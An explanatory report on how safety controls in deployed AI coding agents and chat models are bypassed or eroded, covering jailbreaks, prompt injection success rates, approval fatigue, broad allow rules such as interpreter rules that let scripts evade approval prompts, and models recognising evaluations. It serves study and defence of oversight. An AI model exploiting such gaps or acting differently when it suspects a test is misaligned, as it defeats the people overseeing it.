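# How safety controls in deployed AI systems are bypassed and eroded in use, and how providers can detect it and respond

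## Safety controls in deployed AI systems and the limits of testing before release

A safety control is any technical or procedural measure meant to stop an AI system from causing harm. Companies release AI systems with several controls, such as filters that block dangerous requests, limits on who may use the most capable versions, and prompts for a person to confirm an action before the system takes it. Once a system is in daily use, people and organisations often find reasons to bypass or loosen these controls.

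In a common case, a software developer is working with a coding agent, an AI system that writes code and runs commands on the developer's own computer. Before most commands, the agent stops and shows an approval prompt, which asks the user to confirm the action. The developer has already seen ninety-nine of these prompts that day, all for harmless commands such as running tests, listing a folder or installing a library. The developer can read the hundredth as carefully as the first, or can finish sooner by pressing Enter without reading it, saving a setting that approves every command of this kind, or turning the prompts off altogether. Each of these shortcuts takes a second or two.

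The AI company Anthropic reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, an August 2026 post, that prompts in its coding agent, Claude Code, require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, and that users approve 97% of the prompts. The prompts still appear when they should, and the agent still waits for an answer, but users have become less attentive. Inspecting the software would not reveal that change.

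### The layers of control

The approval prompt is one of several layers of safety controls. Developers combine layers because each can fail, and a harmful event then occurs only if all of them fail. Engineers call this defence in depth. *International AI Safety Report, Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a review of the research by an international group of experts, groups the layers by stage: training, building the product, and monitoring after release.

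Training is the first safety control. The provider (the organisation that develops an AI system or puts it on the market) trains the model to refuse certain requests and may remove dangerous material from the training data. These measures shape how the model tends to behave but don't guarantee that it will behave correctly, because nobody has found a way to specify the right behaviour precisely enough for every real use.

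Safety classifiers are smaller automated systems around the model that check requests, outputs or actions and block those they judge dangerous. One can check a request before the model answers it, and another can check the answer before it reaches the user. Classifiers sometimes miss harmful requests and sometimes block harmless ones. The second kind of error is called a false positive, and providers accept some of these on purpose. For Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin around cybersecurity, which means the classifier blocks a wider band of probably harmless requests in order to miss fewer harmful ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model and its tests, explains that the model had become more capable at cyber work and the classifiers still needed improvement.

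Agents take actions as well as answer questions, so they need further layers of control. Anthropic's *Permission modes* documentation page describes a manual mode in Claude Code, in which the agent asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. The alternative is automatic review, in which a classifier approves or blocks actions in place of the user. Anthropic calls its version auto mode and now uses it by default for sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code, so a developer who still answers many prompts is probably in manual mode by choice or company policy. Another layer is a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and network addresses a command can reach once it has been allowed to run. These limits still apply when a user approves prompts without reading them.

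Access limits determine who can use a system, or which version they get. Anthropic released its September model in two forms. Fable 5.1 went to the general public with safeguards against risky work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards in those fields, went only to vetted individuals and organisations. The last layer is monitoring after the fact. Many products collect telemetry, records of how people use them, and a provider can search these records for abnormal activity. Such monitoring comes too late to prevent the first harm, but it can show whether the other layers have been bypassed or eroded.

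The provider, the deployer and the user can all change these controls. The deployer is the organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or service (here, the developer's employer), and the user is the person who interacts with the system directly.

| Control | What the provider can change | What the deployer can change | What the user can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model training | Everything | Nothing in a hosted model; a great deal in a model whose weights are public | As for the deployer |
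| Input and output classifiers | What they block, and how wide the safety margin is | Can apply for a version with looser classifiers | Can sometimes apply as an individual |
| Approval prompts | The default mode, and which actions no mode approves automatically | Can forbid auto mode or bypass mode and add rules of its own | Can switch modes and save rules, within the deployer's limits |
| Sandbox | Its design | What it lets the agent reach | Often the same, on the user's own machine |
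| Access limits | Whom to admit and whom to exclude | Which employees get accounts | Nothing |
| Monitoring after the fact | What to record and review | Its own logs | Can turn some telemetry off |

The approval prompt is the layer that users can change most easily. In Claude Code, a key combination cycles through the modes mid-session, and a user who switches to auto mode this way isn't asked to confirm. The prompt for a shell command can also include an option that both approves the command and switches to auto mode. Users can also save an allow rule, which lets the agent perform a class of actions without asking. Such a rule might cover only the command that runs a project's tests, or it might cover every command.

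In bypass mode, the agent acts without approval prompts, except for a few actions that Claude Code still stops. Anthropic tells users to use bypass mode only in isolated environments where the agent can do no damage. Administrators can forbid auto mode and bypass mode across an organisation, and Anthropic can turn off auto mode from its servers.

### Bypass, erosion and the people behind them

Bypass means getting past a control that is still switched on. Erosion is the gradual loss of a control's effect because people loosen it, ignore it or switch it off. A developer who turns on bypass mode is eroding a control, despite the mode's name, because the prompts are then off. Someone who tricks a classifier that is running normally is bypassing a control. Both usually have a field incentive behind them, which is a reward or penalty in real use that favours weakening a control, such as saved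 time or lost customers.

Malicious users bypass a control to do the harm it was meant to prevent. They usually use a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to produce output its safeguards should have blocked. Providers train their models against known attacks, but Bengio and colleagues found that attackers routinely devise new ones that work on new models.

Honest users bypass controls to get legitimate work done. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that users who answer many approval prompts become less attentive, a problem called approval fatigue. To avoid it, they can work in a sandbox, which is safe but laborious because it must be configured for each new capability, or they can start the agent with an option that disables every prompt, which is unsafe in most situations.

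*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes another workaround, in which employees with authorised AI tools at work may still use a personal account for certain queries. The employer's controls stay on but do not cover those queries.

When a deployer loosens a control, the change affects everyone the control covers. Anthropic lets an organisation list the code repositories, storage and domains it trusts, so that the auto mode classifier stops blocking routine internal work. Often this corrects a mistake, because the classifier could not otherwise identify what belonged to the organisation. The control erodes when the organisation adds entries that nobody has checked.

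Human oversight can also weaken without any change to a system's settings. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, warn that organisations can keep oversight in name while losing the capacity to scrutinise the system's recommendations. Their perspective paper gives no estimate of how often this happens.

When a provider relaxes a control, it changes the product itself for all its customers at once. A single release can tighten some controls and relax others. Anthropic, for example, widened the safety margin for cybersecurity in the same release that let users at every access level search source code for vulnerabilities. A provider might relax a control because its classifier has become more accurate or because customers were leaving, and outsiders may be unable to tell which.

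The right response depends on who weakened the control, which a single log record may not show. For example, a log may show that a command deleted files without an approval prompt. An attacker may have taken over the session, a developer may have saved a blanket approval rule the month before, the employer may have set a policy, or the provider may have changed a default. Suspending the account is sensible only if an attacker was responsible.

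### What a test before release can settle

Providers test their systems at length before release, but in the full *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) judge that reliable pre-release testing has become harder. Much of the difficulty in predicting whether controls will hold in use arises because a test has to fix conditions that later change.

The designer of a test chooses its users, settings and workload. People who know they are in a test will read prompts that a developer some months into the job no longer reads. Default settings also change after testing. When Anthropic made auto mode the default, earlier measurements of manual mode no longer described the product that new customers start with.

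The length of a session can also affect whether a control works. In auto mode, a user can tell the agent not to push code to a shared repository, and the classifier then blocks attempts to do so. But the software does not store the instruction as a rule. Instead, the classifier rereads the conversation at each check. In a long session the software condenses older messages, so the instruction can be lost. A short test would probably miss this weakness. Anthropic documents it and advises anyone who needs a hard guarantee to write a permanent rule. This is a small example of Kasneci and Kasneci's general point that a system can be safe in static tests and unsafe over time.

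The same input can also produce subtly or even vastly different behaviour from one run to the next, as Rao and colleagues stress, so passing a test once does not show that a control will work every time. Suppose that a control fails on average once in a thousand attempts and that the attempts are independent. Its chance of passing a test of 100 attempts without a failure is 0.999^100, or about 90%. Over 100,000 attempts after release, it would fail about a hundred times.

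Persistent attackers profit from this arithmetic. For models released between April 2024 and July 2025, Bengio and colleagues report on prompt injection, the use of specially built inputs to get round a model's safeguards. Attackers who had ten tries succeeded about half the time. If the tries were independent, that would come to roughly 7% per try, a figure that could look respectable in a test that allowed only one. (Real attackers learn from each failure, so the true pattern is probably less even.)

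Some models also recognise when they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of good behaviour in use. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model behaves as intended).

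More testing would help with some of these difficulties more than others. A provider can reduce the problem of variation by running more trials, but trials cannot show how people will treat a control after six months with it, because that behaviour has not yet happened when the tests are run.

Testing before release is still useful for comparing models. In December 2025 the UK government announced the AI Security Institute's findings on safeguards in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The institute's expert testers had timed how long they took to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. The time rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, roughly a 40-fold improvement, although every system they tested could still be bypassed in some way.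 This is good evidence that attacks have become harder, but it doesn't show how a developer will respond to the hundredth prompt.

Providers also use tests to decide which controls a system needs. For this reason, GovAI, a research organisation that works on AI policy, counts evaluation before release as a safeguard. In GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (August 2026), Duan, Kara and colleagues describe how the results inform both the conditions of release and the design of the other safeguards. In 2025, several companies released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Similarly, Anthropic judged that the model behind Fable 5.1 could help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, though it could not replace rare experts, and released Fable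 5.1 with the biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5. Tests before release can show that a control is needed, but providers have to observe the system in use to find out whether the control still works a year later.

NIST defines post-deployment monitoring as any measurement, continuous or occasional, of an AI system and the components that interact directly with it, once the system is at least partly in operation. Rao and colleagues set out this definition in March 2026, after three workshops and a review of 87 papers. They sort monitoring into six categories: functionality (does the system still work as intended?), operational (is the service consistent across its infrastructure?), human factors (how do people and the system interact, and is the system transparent to them?), security (where is it open to attack and misuse?), compliance (does it meet laws, standards and guidelines?)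 and large-scale impacts (does it promote human flourishing?). The categories overlap, but jailbreaks belong mainly under security and approval fatigue under human factors. Rao and colleagues also listed gaps in current practice and found that security took up a larger share of the published literature than of the workshop discussions, where practitioners gave more of their attention to human factors.

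## Why people drift away from safety rules that cost them time

Long before anyone had to approve a coding agent's commands, researchers were studying why competent people stop following safety rules. Sociologists and engineers studied accidents such as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, while computer scientists studied office workers who reused passwords and clicked through warnings. They disagree about how much of the drift is a mistake, and a provider's response should depend on the answer.

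### Normalization of deviance

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its seven astronauts. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed to close a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas had escaped through it. Engineers had found damaged O-rings after earlier flights, but NASA had kept flying. The sociologist Diane Vaughan went through the records in the US National Archives to find out why. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, her 1996 book on the launch decision popularised the phrase "normalization of deviance".

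Vaughan (1997), in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, restated the argument for wildland firefighters. By "normalized" she means that the people responsible first treated a finding as a sign of danger, then reviewed it and officially reclassified it as acceptable. NASA's engineers had expected no damage to the O-rings. When a booster came back with damage, they analysed it, concluded that a second O-ring would hold if the first failed, and accepted the risk. That decision became the precedent for the next one. Each later decision looked routine, and the people making them did not notice how far they had moved from expecting no damage until after the accident.

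More evidence did not stop the drift, because the engineers had reasons to discount it. Some of it was mixed, as when they found damage, traced it to something as small as a piece of lint, fixed the problem, and then saw several flights without damage. Other evidence was weak. The worst damage yet came in January 1985, after three nights at about −7°C on the launch pad, but the engineers could not show that cold was the cause and thought such a cold spell unlikely to recur. By mid-1985 damage was appearing on every flight, and they took this as a sign that they understood the joint, because they had introduced a new procedure for positioning the rings and had predicted that it would make damage more likely.

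NASA's funding had also come to depend on keeping to the launch schedule, because the agency had won support in Congress by promising that the shuttle would largely pay for itself. An engineer needed strong quantitative evidence, not just a hunch, to interrupt that schedule.

Vaughan found that NASA's managers had followed every launch rule before the Challenger disaster, and that the engineers who objected on the eve of the launch had themselves recommended flying after earlier damage. A compliance audit would have found little wrong, although people often use her phrase "normalization of deviance" to mean that staff cut corners and get away with it. A company that uses AI agents could also gradually accept more risk while following its own rules, if each quarterly review of its allow rules started from the previous quarter's list.

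If the cause lies in the organisation, replacing the people involved should not be enough to prevent a repeat. In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after insulating foam struck it during launch. Vaughan's *System Effects* found that, much as with the O-rings, engineers had come to regard foam strikes as normal after years of them. After Challenger, NASA had transferred or retired the managers responsible and rewritten many procedures. But the programmes still funded the safety offices that oversaw them, and senior reviewers still depended on the project teams for information. Vaughan calls this dependence "structural secrecy". The reviewers kept confirming the judgement of the people they were meant to check, even though nobody was hiding the problem.

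Vaughan's evidence shows in great detail how people can drift away from safety rules. But it comes from two disasters at one agency, so it cannot show how many organisations accept small anomalies for years and turn out to be right.

### Work moves towards the boundary

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) presents a model meant to apply to any hazardous workplace. It represents all the ways of doing a job as a space with three boundaries. Beyond the first, the business fails financially; beyond the second, the workload becomes unacceptable; and beyond the third, the work is no longer safe.

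Workers constantly vary how they do things, because no instruction covers every local circumstance. On their own, these variations would have no overall direction, and Rasmussen compared them to the random movements of molecules in a gas. But workers notice which variations take less effort, and managers encourage those that cost less. Both pressures push work away from overload and financial failure and so towards the safety boundary, even if nobody decides to be unsafe.

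Defence in depth makes this drift hard to see. When several layers protect against the same accident, removing one usually has no visible effect, so the person who removed it learns to expect no consequences. Their safety then depends on what others have done to the remaining layers. For example, a developer who approves prompts without reading them may be relying on the sandbox, while the administrator who loosens the sandbox's restrictions may be relying on the developer to read the prompts.

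Rasmussen saw this pattern in the 1987 ferry disaster at Zeebrugge. People working in different places and at different times had added equipment to the ship, accepted too many passengers and overloaded trucks, changed the docking procedure and put the crew under time pressure. Each was trying to run one part of the operation more cheaply, and none could see the whole operation. Rasmussen concluded that if the final error had not triggered the accident, something else probably would have later.

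Widening the safety margin is a common remedy, but it may achieve little because people adapt and use up the extra room. Rasmussen gives anti-lock brakes as an example. Safety campaigns counter the drift only while they continue, because the pressure to save effort and money never stops. Rasmussen preferred to make the boundary of safe operation visible and let people practise working near it.

Like Vaughan, Rasmussen reasoned largely from accidents, so his evidence has the same bias towards cases that ended badly. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation of his account that reproduces the drift in a variety of scenarios. This suggests that the pressures he described are enough to produce drift, but it is weaker evidence about real workplaces, where other pressures may be stronger.

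### Rules that cost more than they save

Vaughan and Rasmussen both describe people who fail to see a danger growing. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, thought that computer users who ignored security advice often saw the danger quite well. In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), he argued that ignoring the advice was economically rational because following it would cost users more than it saved them.

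Suppose that a fraction p of users fall victim to some attack each year, and that each victim suffers harm H. Advice that lowers this fraction by Δp saves the average user Δp × H a year. It is worth following only if

cost of following the advice < Δp × H.

Even perfect advice can save the average user no more time than the probability of falling victim multiplied by the hours a victim loses, which is very little for rare attacks. If an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim loses 10 hours, advice that eliminated the attack would be worth at most 0.98 seconds of each user's time a day.

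Following security advice can take far more time than it saves. Herley estimated that 0.37% of users fell for phishing (fake websites that steal passwords) each year. If each victim lost 10 hours, the average user lost 2.2 minutes a year to phishing. A user who spent one minute a day inspecting web addresses would spend 365 minutes a year, or 164 times as much. Banks also reimbursed most of the stolen money, so even careless users rarely bore the full financial loss.

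Herley's example of browser warnings about invalid security certificates is the closest to an approval prompt. He found no evidence that such a warning had ever saved a user from harm. Attackers mostly avoided certificates, so nearly all the warnings were false positives caused by legitimate sites with expired or misconfigured ones.

If Herley is right, frightening people with the worst case will change little, because they respond to the average case. Making the rule quicker to follow or aiming it at the people most at risk should work better. He thought security experts had treated users' time as if it had no value, but he did not think the advice was bad in itself.

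The calculation needs p, which Herley concedes nobody knows for many attacks, so he uses users' behaviour to judge whether the advice is worth following. This measure is weak because a user who had never thought about the risk would also ignore the advice. *By revisiting security training through economics principles* (2020), a post on Bentham's Gaze by a researcher at University College London, makes the more modest claim that employees settle for decisions that seem good enough rather than searching for the best one. Such people could easily keep a habit after the risk had changed.

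Herley weighs each piece of advice mainly on its own merits, but each rule a person follows also leaves less patience for the others. For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or did not follow security policies. The employees' decisions depended on what they thought they would personally gain or lose by complying. The researchers proposed that each person has a limited budget for compliance. Every security task uses some of it, and an employee who has used it up starts looking for ways around the next one.

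*Designing for the Human Element in Security*, a set of slides, notes that the perceived burden of a rule matters more than its measurable burden, and that the burden builds up across tasks. It also depends on what the rule interrupts. Sasse and colleagues later cited an experiment from 2000 in which people would not spend a minute logging in to a system they wanted to use for only a couple of minutes.

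If people have a compliance budget, they may ignore a worthwhile rule because of the demands other rules make on them, which Herley's simple inequality does not predict. A developer who would read a sensible approval prompt at nine in the morning might ignore it at four in the afternoon, after a morning of password resets, security training and harmless prompts. An employer could then improve attention to the prompt without changing it, by removing a pointless demand elsewhere.

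Seventeen interviews can uncover reasons for not complying, but they are too few to show how common those reasons are. Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse (2013), in *"Comply or Die" Is Dead*, followed up with 126 employees and again found that conflict with productive work was the main reason. These are still people's own explanations, and it is more comfortable to say that a rule got in the way of work than to admit to not bothering with it.

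### A worked example: who gains from reading the prompt?

Herley's method applies directly to a coding agent. The numbers in this example are invented.

A developer gets 100 approval prompts a day, and reading each one properly takes 10 seconds. That comes to 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes a day. One prompt in 5,000 is dangerous, so a dangerous prompt arrives on average every 50 working days. A developer who reads carefully catches 80% of these. The expected daily saving from reading is therefore

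0.8 × (cost of a miss) ÷ 50.

Suppose the developer needs two hours to clean up after a miss. Reading then saves 0.8 × 120 ÷ 50 minutes, or about 2 minutes a day. But it takes 17 minutes a day, so a developer who stops reading saves about 15 minutes a day overall.

Now suppose that the same miss takes up 100 hours of the employer's staff time, because other people have to restore data, investigate the incident and deal with customers. Reading saves the employer 96 minutes a day. Even after subtracting all 17 minutes of reading, the employer gains well over an hour a day.

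The break-even point is a loss of about 17 hours. When the developer would lose less than that from a miss and the employer would lose more, their interests in the same prompt conflict. Better training would not remove this conflict, because the developer may already fully understand the risk. The employer could make the developer bear more of the loss, but that might also encourage people to hide incidents.

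Reducing the time spent reading prompts could align their interests again. If a filter removed 90% of the prompts, all of them harmless, reading the remaining ten would take 100 seconds a day, slightly less than the 2 minutes it saves the developer. Reading them would then benefit both sides, although only just. Real filters also remove some dangerous prompts, which would reduce the gain.

### When nothing has gone wrong yet

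The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI agents in a December 2025 essay. In the central passage, quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog (Willison, 2025), Rehberger argues that companies are coming to treat the output of language models as reliable when it is not. A model may fail to follow its instructions, especially if an attacker has hidden other instructions in a document or web page that the model reads. Companies nevertheless let its output trigger actions with real consequences. Most of the time this goes well, so they mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security and relax. Some stop human review altogether because "it worked last time".

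Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, made a related argument in June 2026 about the people who approve agents' actions. In The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*, he argues that human approval quickly fails as a safeguard because attention lapses. The article also lists normalization of deviance as one of the causes. Both men identify a mechanism that others can test, but neither measures how far companies have drifted.

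The comparison with NASA is also weaker than it seems. NASA's engineers saw damage to the O-rings and explained it away, whereas a developer who approves commands without reading them may see no sign of a problem. With no warning signs to explain away, the developer can drift more easily from the rule. But the developer's confidence is also harder to fault, because the lack of incidents sometimes means there is no problem.

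A month without a dangerous prompt is weak evidence that reading prompts is unnecessary. In the invented example, a developer who stopped reading would receive 2,000 prompts in a month of 20 working days. At a danger rate of 1 in 5,000, the chance that none of them was dangerous is (1 − 1/5,000)^2,000, or about 67%. About two in three developers would therefore receive no dangerous prompts that month, and might well conclude that reading had been a waste of time. To rule out a danger rate of 1 in 5,000 with 95% confidence, a developer would need roughly 15,000 consecutive safe prompts, which would take 150 working days. Even then, the developer would have to be able to recognise a dangerous command afterwards, and a new model or tool could change the rate.

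An employer with 150 such developers could collect the same number of prompts in one day, if the developers did similar work and somebody checked what they had approved. Attackers can wait until people have relaxed, so a clean record on accidents is weaker evidence about attacks.

### Telling drift from justified trust

There is a serious argument that checking less is often right. People check reliable tools less, and should, because checking safe commands leaves less attention for risky ones. Rasmussen thought many departures from the rules were sensible. Even in nuclear power plants, operators modify written instructions, often for good reasons such as workload and timing, and civil servants can stage a strike by following every rule. He also thought working close to a known boundary might be safer than demanding large safety margins that later erode unpredictably.

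Herley adds that experts tend to exaggerate rare harms. On this view, the very high approval rate that Anthropic reported for Claude Code may partly reflect good judgement, since most of the commands probably deserved approval. A user who reads every prompt and finds almost all of them harmless could have the same approval rate as one who reads none.

The timing of the change is more informative. If a company relaxes its checks after measuring the agent's errors, trust is a plausible explanation. If people check less as a deadline approaches while the agent's error rate stays the same, Rasmussen's pressures are the more likely cause. Paperwork is not enough to establish which explanation is right, because NASA had reviews for every flight. Investigators have to compare current practice with the original standard and ask whether anyone set a limit in advance that would have stopped the loosening.

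Justified trust should also be selective. A developer with good reason to trust an agent might approve test runs at a glance but still read a command that deletes a database. If the developer starts approving both equally quickly, or gets faster with each prompt answered that day, fatigue is a better explanation. Experimenters can measure that decline in attention directly. Managers should be careful about making reading time a target, since people can leave a prompt open while they do something else. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to lose its value once people aim for it.

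People's response to a near miss is another test of whether their trust rests on evidence. If it does, they should check more until new evidence comes in, as they should after the provider replaces the model. In a drifting organisation, people explain the near miss, accept it and carry on as before, and a slightly worse event now counts as normal.

The most direct evidence would combine the share of dangerous prompts that users catch with how often real danger occurs. An employer could measure the first with seeded tests, which are harmless imitations of dangerous cases inserted into normal work, and the second with an independent review of approved actions. A user who fails every seeded test may still be right to skip the prompts if danger is rare enough and a miss does little harm. To find out, the employer would multiply the rate of missed dangers by the total harm from a miss, including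 harm to colleagues and customers, and compare the result with the time that careful reading would take.

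## What usage records show about users loosening controls

A coding agent can record the prompts it shows, the answers it gets and the settings people save, so its provider can see much of this drift without interviewing anyone. Anthropic has published more of these records than any other company. In February 2026 it reported how people's supervision of Claude Code changed with experience, and interpreted the change as users learning to supervise the agent in a different way. In August 2026 it published counts of approvals, saved rules and permission modes, and this time its interpretation was that many users were clicking "approve" by reflex.

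### More automatic approval, and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines interactive Claude Code use by people who opened accounts after 19 September 2025. Among users with fewer than 50 previous sessions, about 20% of sessions used full auto-approval, meaning that Claude worked without any manual approval. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Manual approval was the default at the time, so someone had to choose full auto-approval. Auto mode had not yet been released, so no classifier was checking the actions in the user's place.

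Interruptions also rose with experience. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%. A turn starts when Claude begins work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Anthropic interpreted the two trends together as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users who approve every step rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic therefore advised policymakers against requiring human approval of every action, which it thought would add friction without necessarily improving safety.

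Some of the rise in auto-approval may reflect which users remain in the sample at 750 sessions. Anthropic published its results 152 days after the cut-off for new accounts, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. Lighter users drop out of the curve long before that point, and the heavy users who remain may have preferred full auto-approval from the start. Anthropic attributed the gradual rise to steadily growing trust. Tracking only the heavy users from their first session would show how much of the rise came from people changing their habits.

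### What users approve and what they save

The August figures count several different things, and it is easy to run them together.

| What Anthropic counted | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals | Permission prompts | 97% |
| Rejections | Plans the agent put forward | 39% |
| People who had written an allow rule for shell commands (June 2026) | Active command-line users | 49.5% |
| People who had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command | Users | 62% |
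| Sessions that started in bypass mode | Interactive sessions | 25% |

Anthropic had put the approval rate at 93% in March 2026. If it counted the same way both times, rejections fell from 7% to 3% of prompts in about five months. Growing fatigue could explain the fall, but so could better models that propose fewer bad commands. The mix of people answering prompts also changes, because anyone who switches to bypass mode stops receiving them.

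Users reject 39% of the plans in which the agent sets out what it intends to do, which is some evidence that they don't simply agree to whatever it suggests. But people reject plans for reasons that have little to do with safety, such as preferring a different design, and they see far fewer plans than commands. The gap between 39% and 3% therefore exaggerates the difference in attention.

The figures on allow rules are more worrying, because they describe a lasting change to the control. Anthropic reported that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules for interpreters, which are programs such as Python and Node.js that run whatever script they receive. It regards allowing an interpreter as essentially equivalent to allowing any command. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all active command-line users or only of those who had written rules. In the first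 case, 48% of users have a very broad rule, and nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a broad one. In the second, the share is about 24% of users.

The share with an allow rule was also growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. But saved rules persist, so a rule added in January still counts in June, and the share can keep rising even if people write new rules no faster than before. The 62% figure can also mislead, because someone who clicked "don't ask again" just once counts the same as someone who never works with prompts on. The 25% of sessions that start in bypass mode is a better guide to how often prompts are off altogether, although a few heavy users could account for many of those sessions.

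### How one allow rule can empty the control

An allow rule for Python lets the agent run any Python program without asking, and a Python program can delete files, read stored passwords, send data over the network or start other programs. Claude Code would still ask before running a direct command to delete a folder, but not before running a Python script that deletes the same folder.

The agent can take this route without a hidden motive, because writing a short script is often the ordinary way to do a job. The session remains in manual mode. The user keeps answering prompts for other commands, and may reasonably believe that nothing serious can happen without a click. An administrator who checked only whether bypass mode was off would find nothing wrong.

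Anthropic's design for auto mode treats such rules as a security gap. When a user enters auto mode, the software suspends blanket rules for the shell, for interpreters and for package managers' run commands, because otherwise the commands most able to do damage would never reach the classifier. Narrow rules stay in force. The broad rules return when the user leaves auto mode, so manual mode is still weakened. Anthropic also admits that any list of dangerous rules will be incomplete.

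An outside count also suggests that users loosen controls. The security company UpGuard (2026) collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had left in public repositories on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Of these files, 14.5% allowed any Python script, 14.4% allowed any Node.js script, 2.6% allowed the agent to open a shell directly, and 22.2% allowed the command that deletes files, with any arguments. Only 1.1% contained a rule forbidding anything.

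The second most common permission in the collection, at 29%, was for a utility that searches for files. The utility also has an option that runs other commands, so some users probably granted more access than they realised. Developers can also loosen controls by accepting a suggestion from Claude Code. When an agent repeats similar actions, the product offers to save a rule, which has to be loose enough to cover the next variation. UpGuard found that the rule can end up allowing a command with any arguments.

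UpGuard's percentages are lower than Anthropic's, but the two are hard to compare. UpGuard counted settings files, each belonging to one project, whereas Anthropic counted users, who may have many projects and were included if they had even one broad rule. Developers normally keep these files out of shared repositories, so the ones UpGuard found may come from developers who are less careful than most.

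OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff, who presumably know the risks better than most users. Its coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox and by default asks before doing anything outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that a "sizable minority" of internal users had allowed every command beginning with "python", but gives no percentage. One settings file always allowed a command that starts another Codex session with its usual checks off. The paper also describes frustrated users switching to Full Access, Codex's equivalent of bypass mode, or approving commands they don't fully understand.

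### What fewer stops are worth

The prompts are more frustrating when the agent stops more often. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analysed a week of records from June 2026, covering 3.2 million users of GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant. The median session included 13 tool calls (single actions such as reading a file or running a command), but one session in ten included more than 111. Many of these actions need no approval under any settings, but a rule that seems unnecessary in a typical session could still save dozens of interruptions in a long one.

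A sandbox removes many interruptions without users having to give anything up. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that approval fatigue appeared within weeks of Claude Code's launch, and that adding a sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%. Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, found that its sandboxed agents stopped 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. In an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox, and each of the other 720 would have interrupted someone in manual mode.

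*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers from January to April 2026, as Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI spread through the company. It compared early adopters with engineers who used neither tool to estimate what the adopters would have produced without them. Adopters merged about 24% more pull requests (finished batches of code changes) than that estimate, with a 95% interval of 14.5% to 33.7%, and the gain did not clearly fade over the four months.

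Engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used the tools on three days than in their own weeks without them, and 50% more in weeks when they used them on five or more days. Some of that difference may come from easier work in the weeks of heavier use, and merged pull requests are a rough measure of value. Still, a developer who has come to rely on gains of this size has a strong incentive to remove whatever slows the agent down.

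In the study of Copilot CLI, engineers were also more likely to try the tool if their colleagues used it. Where more than a quarter of the people under the same senior manager used it, the odds of a first try were 216% higher than where nobody did. If the chance of a first try in a given week were 5% where nobody used it, for example, it would be about 14% in those groups. Engineers whose own manager used the tool had 82% higher odds of trying it. Murphy-Hill et al. could not separate the influence of colleagues from the tendency of similar people to work together.

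They did not measure approval settings, allow rules or bypass mode, so their results show the incentive to loosen controls but not whether users did so. Settings could plausibly spread the same way, since a colleague who demonstrates the tool may well pass on a configuration with no approval prompts. An employer could check this by seeing whether the same broad allow rules cluster within teams.

Anthropic comes closer to measuring how much the permission prompts themselves slow developers down. Among business customers that adopted auto mode, people using it shipped about 25% more pull requests. Those people may have been the more active developers to begin with, and Anthropic published the number in a post recommending auto mode.

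### Lost oversight, or a different kind?

The rising interruption rate is the best evidence that experienced users are still supervising, though how much it shows depends on why they interrupt. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the largest group, users supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in another 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Less often, users already had the help they needed, wanted to take the next step themselves, or had changed their requirements. Stopping a dangerous action is not among the common reasons on the published list, though a correction can prevent one. These users are clearly watching whether the work is going well, but noticing that a command is about to send a password to a stranger takes a different skill.

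It is also unclear whether the interruptions happen in auto-approved sessions, because Anthropic plots auto-approval and interruptions as separate curves. Suppose that 40% of experienced users' sessions run on full auto-approval and that all sessions have the same number of turns. An overall interruption rate of 9% could then mean 15% in the auto-approved sessions and 5% in the rest, which would be good evidence that users actively watch the sessions they auto-approve. It could equally mean no interruptions in the auto-approved sessions and 15% in the others. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the rate for auto-approved sessions alone, and it presumably has the data.

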